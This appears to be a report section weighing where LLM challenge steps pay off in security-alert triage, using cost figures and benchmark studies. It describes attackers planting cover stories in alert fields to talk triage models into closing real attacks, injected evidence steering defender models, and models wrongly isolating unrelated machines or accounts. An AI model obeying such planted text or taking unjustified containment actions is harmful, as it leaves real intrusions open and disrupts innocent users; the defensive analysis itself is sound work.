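In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, AIDA costs $930 a day more in tokens than a single pass and sends analysts about 107 more false escalations. That is about $8.70 per extra false escalation, which pays for a little under nine minutes of an analyst's time at an assumed $60 an hour. If each review takes longer than that, the extra labor costs more than the extra tokens.

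The assumed wage is close to the median US pay of $62.11 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Employers also pay for benefits and equipment, so the real break-even time is shorter.

Published review times fall on both sides of nine minutes. Erbacher assumes 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each, while Khanna and colleagues put a detection at roughly an hour. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, explains part of the spread by noting that most industry figures measure elapsed time, which includes waiting, rather than analyst effort. Its own estimate for a low-severity alert is ten minutes, with two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. That estimate is based on experience and a review by senior practitioners, not measurement.

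*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports measured times from a working SOC where analysts used an AI assistant. Three analysts closed 100 tickets between them, with median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. These times include interruptions, and one analyst estimated that a novel ticket could take up to an hour. A user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that people needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert.

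| Source of the review time | Minutes per alert | Cost of 107 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Erbacher | 5 | $535 |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, fastest analyst | 7.6 | $813 |
| *From Hype to ROI*, low severity | 10 | $1,070 |
| *SherAgent*, high severity | 10 to 20 | $1,070 to $2,140 |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, slowest analyst | 20.6 | $2,204 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 60 | $6,420 |

Each extra attack alert that AIDA catches costs about $400 in tokens and labor if reviews take five minutes, and about $2,000 if they take an hour. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the extra tokens would cost about 50 cents per extra false escalation, as much as half a minute of an analyst's time. Labor would then make up most of the cost at every review time in the table, if Luna made no more mistakes than GPT-4.1, which nobody has tested.

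### Before any model runs

Triage costs least when no model has to read the alert. In Canale's simulated company, 422,509 events a day produce 4,732 signals and 85 alerts for the model. All the detection computing costs about $0.0001 a day, while a single model call costs between $0.0008 and $0.009. Merging duplicates and closing known harmless patterns before calling the model therefore costs almost nothing.

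*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, tested such a filter at a working SOC that uses Wazuh. The filter compares each alert with patterns that analysts have already confirmed as harmless and closes exact matches. Of 60 real alerts from May and June 2026, it closed nine (15%), in 0.1 seconds on average and without using any tokens. The analysts agreed with all nine closures. They had chosen which alerts to submit, often because they were ambiguous, so a full queue might contain a larger share of familiar patterns. At AIDA's price, closing 15% of 10,000 daily alerts with the filter would save about $163 a day.

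Filters like this tend to grow. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions, which make a rule ignore some harmless activity, 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one for an attack technique as when other rules also covered it.

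This is probably because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. One rule in the collection detects programs that load a Windows library used to manage backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. The rule has had 27 exclusions, and 24 remain. One covers every program under the "Program Files" folder. In a comment, the maintainer tells users to replace it with the names of specific programs, but the exclusion hasn't changed in three and a half years.

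Some of these gaps are easy for attackers to use. Of the exclusions that name a file path, 64% apply to any program with the right file name, even one that runs without special privileges. For one third, the attacker needs write access to a protected folder.

SigmaHQ's rules serve many organizations, and a single SOC may keep its own list tidier. But a filter in front of the model needs the same care, because the alerts it closes get neither a verdict nor a challenge. A SOC can give each pattern an expiry date and limit the pattern to things an intruder can't easily choose, such as a specific scheduled job on a specific server. It can also send a few filtered alerts through the full investigation.

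### On every first verdict

Challenging every verdict is the weakest use of the step, because most of the money goes to closures that the challenge doesn't change. In tests where Tsegai and colleagues removed roles from AIDA, the Adversary and the Judge together accounted for about 30,250 tokens per alert, or 9.7 cents at the GPT-4.1 price. The table applies that cost and the main run's error rates to the queue of 10,000 alerts.

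| Proposed verdicts that the challenge reviews | Reviews per day | Token cost per day | False escalations removed | Missed attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | $968 | 303 | 0 |
| Escalations only | 430 | $42 | 303 | 0 |
| Closures only | 9,570 | $926 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing everything costs $3.20 per false escalation removed, which is defensible when even a five-minute review costs $5. But 96% of the total spending changes no verdict, and a SOC could get the same result for $42.

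### Before escalation

The counts behind the table come from the main ALERT-BENCH run. AIDA escalated 230 of the 1,247 alerts after its Judge reversed 31 proposed escalations, so the Strategist had proposed 261. Challenging only those 261 would have kept all 31 reversals and avoided 986 reviews, or 79% of the total. All seven reversals that Tsegai and colleagues describe in their second scenario were also of proposed escalations.

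In the 10,000-alert queue, running the Strategist on every alert and the challenge only on proposed escalations would cost about $257 a day. That is $95 more than a single pass, instead of $930 more. The extra tokens would then cost about 90 cents for each extra false escalation, less than the cost of a minute of an analyst's time.

Running the Judge only when the Adversary rated its objection above 0.5 would have cut costs further without changing any verdicts. The Adversary's rating was 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned and 0.2 or lower in all 1,216 that it upheld, so the Judge would have handled 31 alerts instead of 1,247. The cutoff was chosen from these same results, so it still needs to be tested on new alerts, and another model's scores may not separate the two groups as cleanly.

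The danger at this stage is that the challenge closes a real attack. The Judge reversed none of the 218 attack alerts that the Strategist wanted to escalate, but with that many cases the true reversal rate could still be as high as 1.4% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, the challenge would close one attack alert about every seven or eight days in the example queue. If reviews take five minutes, it would also save about $1,500 of labor a day, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack alert costs less than about $11,000. If reviews take an hour, that limit rises to about $136,000.

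One attack can raise many alerts, so analysts may still catch it when the model wrongly closes one of them. Canale combined the best components into a complete pipeline and ran it in three simulated worlds. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst. A SOC whose detectors raise several alerts per attack can therefore accept more risk in closing alerts than one whose detectors often raise only one.

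A challenge before escalation can still be useless if it is triggered for the wrong alerts. In WARDEN, an investigating model scores each alert from 0 to 100. It closes those below 30, marks those above 70 as attacks, and sends the rest to human review. It calls a challenger when the score is between 30 and 70, when the detection rule has a very high severity, or when the alert suggests ransomware or a web attack.

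The challenger ran on 35 of the 60 alerts and never changed a verdict's category. It changed the confidence score in four cases, by 10 to 15 points. Each challenge used 25,374 tokens on average, which would cost about seven cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Challenged alerts took about two minutes longer than the others, though some of that may be because they were harder.

The rule for calling the challenger probably explains much of this. All 32 verdicts of "needs human review" fall in the score range that calls the challenger, so if the system followed its own rules, at least 32 of the 35 challenged alerts were going to an analyst anyway. A challenge could save work on these only by lowering the score below 30. Analysts also rated only one of the 60 investigations as wrong, so there were few mistakes to fix. Zane reports that challenges also led to corrected labels for attack techniques and prompted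 the investigator to fill gaps in the evidence. These changes may help the analyst, but the thesis doesn't measure how much time they save.

### Before closing

AIDA's Strategist proposed 986 closures, seven of them wrong, and the challenge changed none. With only seven mistakes, the challenge could have a true repair rate as high as 35% and still miss them all by chance.

AIDA closes about one attack alert every three days in the example queue. If the repair rate really is 35%, challenging every closure would recover about one every nine days. At $926 a day, each recovered alert would cost around $8,500. At a 5% repair rate, each would cost about $60,000. Zane cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.4 million. By that figure, the expense would be justified at the 35% rate if more than one in 500 missed attack alerts led to such a breach, and at the 5% rate if more than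 one in about 75 did. If the challenge repairs nothing, as on the benchmark, the expense isn't justified however much a breach costs.

A SOC can improve these odds by challenging only the closures where a mistake is more likely or more harmful. The harm depends heavily on the machine. Suppose one closure in 30,000 is wrong, roughly AIDA's rate in the example, and challenges correct a tenth of those mistakes. If a missed attack on an ordinary laptop costs $10,000, challenging a closure there is worth about three cents, less than the ten cents it costs. If a missed attack on the server that controls everyone's logins costs $1 million, a challenge there is worth more than three dollars.

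Closures that depend on text an attacker could have written are also worth challenging. Canale had a model play an attacker who writes cover stories in fields such as a command line or a written justification. The attacker saw only the verdict and then tried again. A small Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks without any cover story. Cover stories got 22% of the others closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It closed 4 of 28 attacks without a cover story and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts gained nothing. In one successful cover story, the attacker claimed that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE is site reliability engineering).

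The challenge at this stage should therefore require naming and retrieving a record that the attacker couldn't write. A trigger that adds the Adversary's opinion without another round of searching would probably produce the same result as the 986 closures.

Empty searches are a useful warning sign for simple systems. Across the five simpler styles on ALERT-BENCH, 18% of closures that followed only empty searches were missed attacks, compared with 9% of closures where at least one search found something. Four of AIDA's seven misses also followed at least one empty search.

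AIDA also gets empty results on harmless alerts. It makes an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert, and only 2.78 of them return records. A trigger that fires after any empty search would therefore cover most closures and save little. A narrower trigger could fire when the search for the alert's main address, account or file finds nothing except the alert itself. That happened in the one attack AIDA missed in the second scenario.

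Another approach is to limit which alerts the model may close. Canale's complete pipeline keeps the 90% confidence rule for closures and sends high-risk alerts, along with rare and severe signals, to analysts before any model call. Across the three worlds, detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Sending high-risk alerts straight to analysts also reduced model calls by 19%.

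On three new worlds, however, the model missed four attacks under the same limits. A fixed limit can't keep the model from missing an attack that the detectors rate as low risk, so the triggers above could still help in those cases.

### Before containment

Making the model argue for alternative explanations is most worth paying for just before software isolates a machine or disables an account. A mistake at that point immediately interrupts someone's work, and these actions are much rarer than alerts, so even a thorough review of each one adds little to the total cost.

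In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models with this power, each in 40 simulated incidents. Another language model plays an attacker who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. Some of the evidence contains text meant to steer the defending model toward the wrong action. Software scores only the defending model's actions, not its written report.

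| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments that followed a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took containment action against unrelated machines, accounts or domains. For every ten correct actions, they took about four wrong ones. In the last column, a check counts only if the model fetched trusted evidence about the specific target before acting on it.

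Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong containment, but most of its advantage over GPT-5.2 comes from incidents in which it contained nothing. Among the incidents where a model acted, the share with a wrong containment was 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 83% for GPT-5.2. OpenSec doesn't penalize a failure to contain the attack, so we can't tell from its scores whether holding back was worth the risk.

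Forty incidents per model is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 31% to 60% for Sonnet's 45%, and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's 82.5%. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may use these tools less readily.

Barnes did not test a challenge step, but the last column suggests trying a cheaper check first. Software could block any containment action until the model has fetched trusted evidence about the target. Depending on the model, this would have delayed 46% to 63% of the actions, including some correct ones, without using tokens on an argument. A challenger could then examine whether the evidence supports the action.

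Delay matters more at containment than anywhere else in the pipeline. Suppose half of the proposed containments are wrong, each wrong one costs $5,000 in lost work, and the challenge stops half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The challenge then saves an average of $1,250 per proposal, but it delays the half that are right. If it takes two minutes, as in WARDEN, it saves money overall unless a real intruder does more than $1,250 of damage per minute. If it takes four seconds, about as long as AIDA's Adversary and Judge seem to need, the break-even point is $37,500 per minute.

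Ransomware already encrypting a file server could easily exceed the lower limit. In such cases, a SOC can isolate the machine first, run the challenge while it is offline, and reconnect it if the objection holds. This works well for a laptop, but less well for a payment system that loses money every second it is down.

The challenger also needs the power to stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the server vpn-gw-1. An analyst agent correctly objected that the attack had come from vpn-gw-2 and asked the lead to contain that server instead. The lead replied that it could not authorize the change and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own record. The final records still listed the wrong server, even in the analyst's own field for the contained machine.

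Under the rule, an objection that nobody has to act on has no chance of repairing anything. But giving the challenger full control isn't a good solution either, because AIDA made more false escalations when the Adversary had the final say. It is safer to let an objection pause containment until a judge or a person has checked it. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for all high-impact decisions.

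### After closing

Checking a random sample of closed alerts doesn't delay any verdict, and it can show whether the earlier stages are working. The sample has to be large, because missed attacks are rare among closures. If a share *m* of the closed alerts are attacks, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*) ≈ 3/*m*

If one closure in 100 is a missed attack, 300 checks are enough, but a SOC needs about 3,000 if the rate is one in 1,000. In the example queue, Direct-Prompt closes about four attack alerts a day among 9,984 closures, so the SOC would need about 7,400 checks. AIDA closes about one attack alert every three days, which would require about 95,000 checks.

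People would need more than 600 hours to do the 7,400 checks at five minutes each. AIDA could do them for about $800 and would catch most of Direct-Prompt's misses. It would be a poor check on its own closures, though, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. Checking those closures would require a different model, different evidence or a person.

A SOC can measure the miss rate far more efficiently by adding staged attack alerts to the queue than by reviewing random closures, because every alert it checks is then a known attack. The architecture that Canale studied already includes simulated attacks. If a system closes 3.1% of attack alerts, as AIDA did, the SOC needs about 95 staged alerts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, compared with 95,000 random closures. If the system closes 10% of attack alerts, 29 staged alerts are enough.

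Staged attacks cover only what the team thought to stage. Canale's complete pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of the others, so a test using only familiar attacks would have greatly overstated its detection rate. A random sample can turn up unfamiliar attacks, though slowly, which is a good reason to use both staged attacks and random sampling.

### The case for treating every alert alike

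One serious argument for running the same procedure on every alert, despite the case above for being selective, is that it makes audits easier. If every alert goes through a search, an objection and a ruling before it is closed, an investigator looking into a breach can compare the missed alert with thousands of others. In a selective system, the investigator must also find out which triggers were in force that day and why none of them fired.

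If only certain closures are challenged, an intruder can also try to avoid a challenge by starting from an unimportant machine or copying a pattern that the filter ignores. The file-name exclusions in SigmaHQ's rules show how easy this can be. Canale's simulated attacker improved its cover stories using only the verdicts, and a real one could search for a gap in the triggers the same way if it can see how the SOC reacts.

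Triggers also need upkeep, which can cost more than they save when the model is cheap. Running all of AIDA on 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $61 at GPT-6 Luna's prices. Selecting alerts could save at most that much, which is about the cost of an hour of an analyst's time. If writing, testing and reviewing the triggers takes more than an hour a day, scrutinizing every alert is cheaper, as long as the cheap model is accurate enough. With GPT-6.2 Astra, AIDA would cost $4,888 a day, so selecting alerts could save thousands of dollars daily.

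Treating every alert the same way has weaknesses too. It doesn't protect equally against all attacks, as AIDA's seven missed attacks show. Attackers can also practice against a procedure that never varies, and the extra investigations make it easier to flood the system with decoys.

Random challenges would keep some of the advantages of both. If a SOC challenged 5% of all closures at random, in addition to those its triggers pick out, the cost in the example would be about $46 a day at GPT-4.1's prices. Every kind of alert would have some chance of being challenged, and if an attack raised ten alerts, there would be a 40% chance that the random draw included at least one. Challenges have not yet corrected a wrong closure without new evidence, so each of these reviews should include at least one search that the first investigation didn't make.
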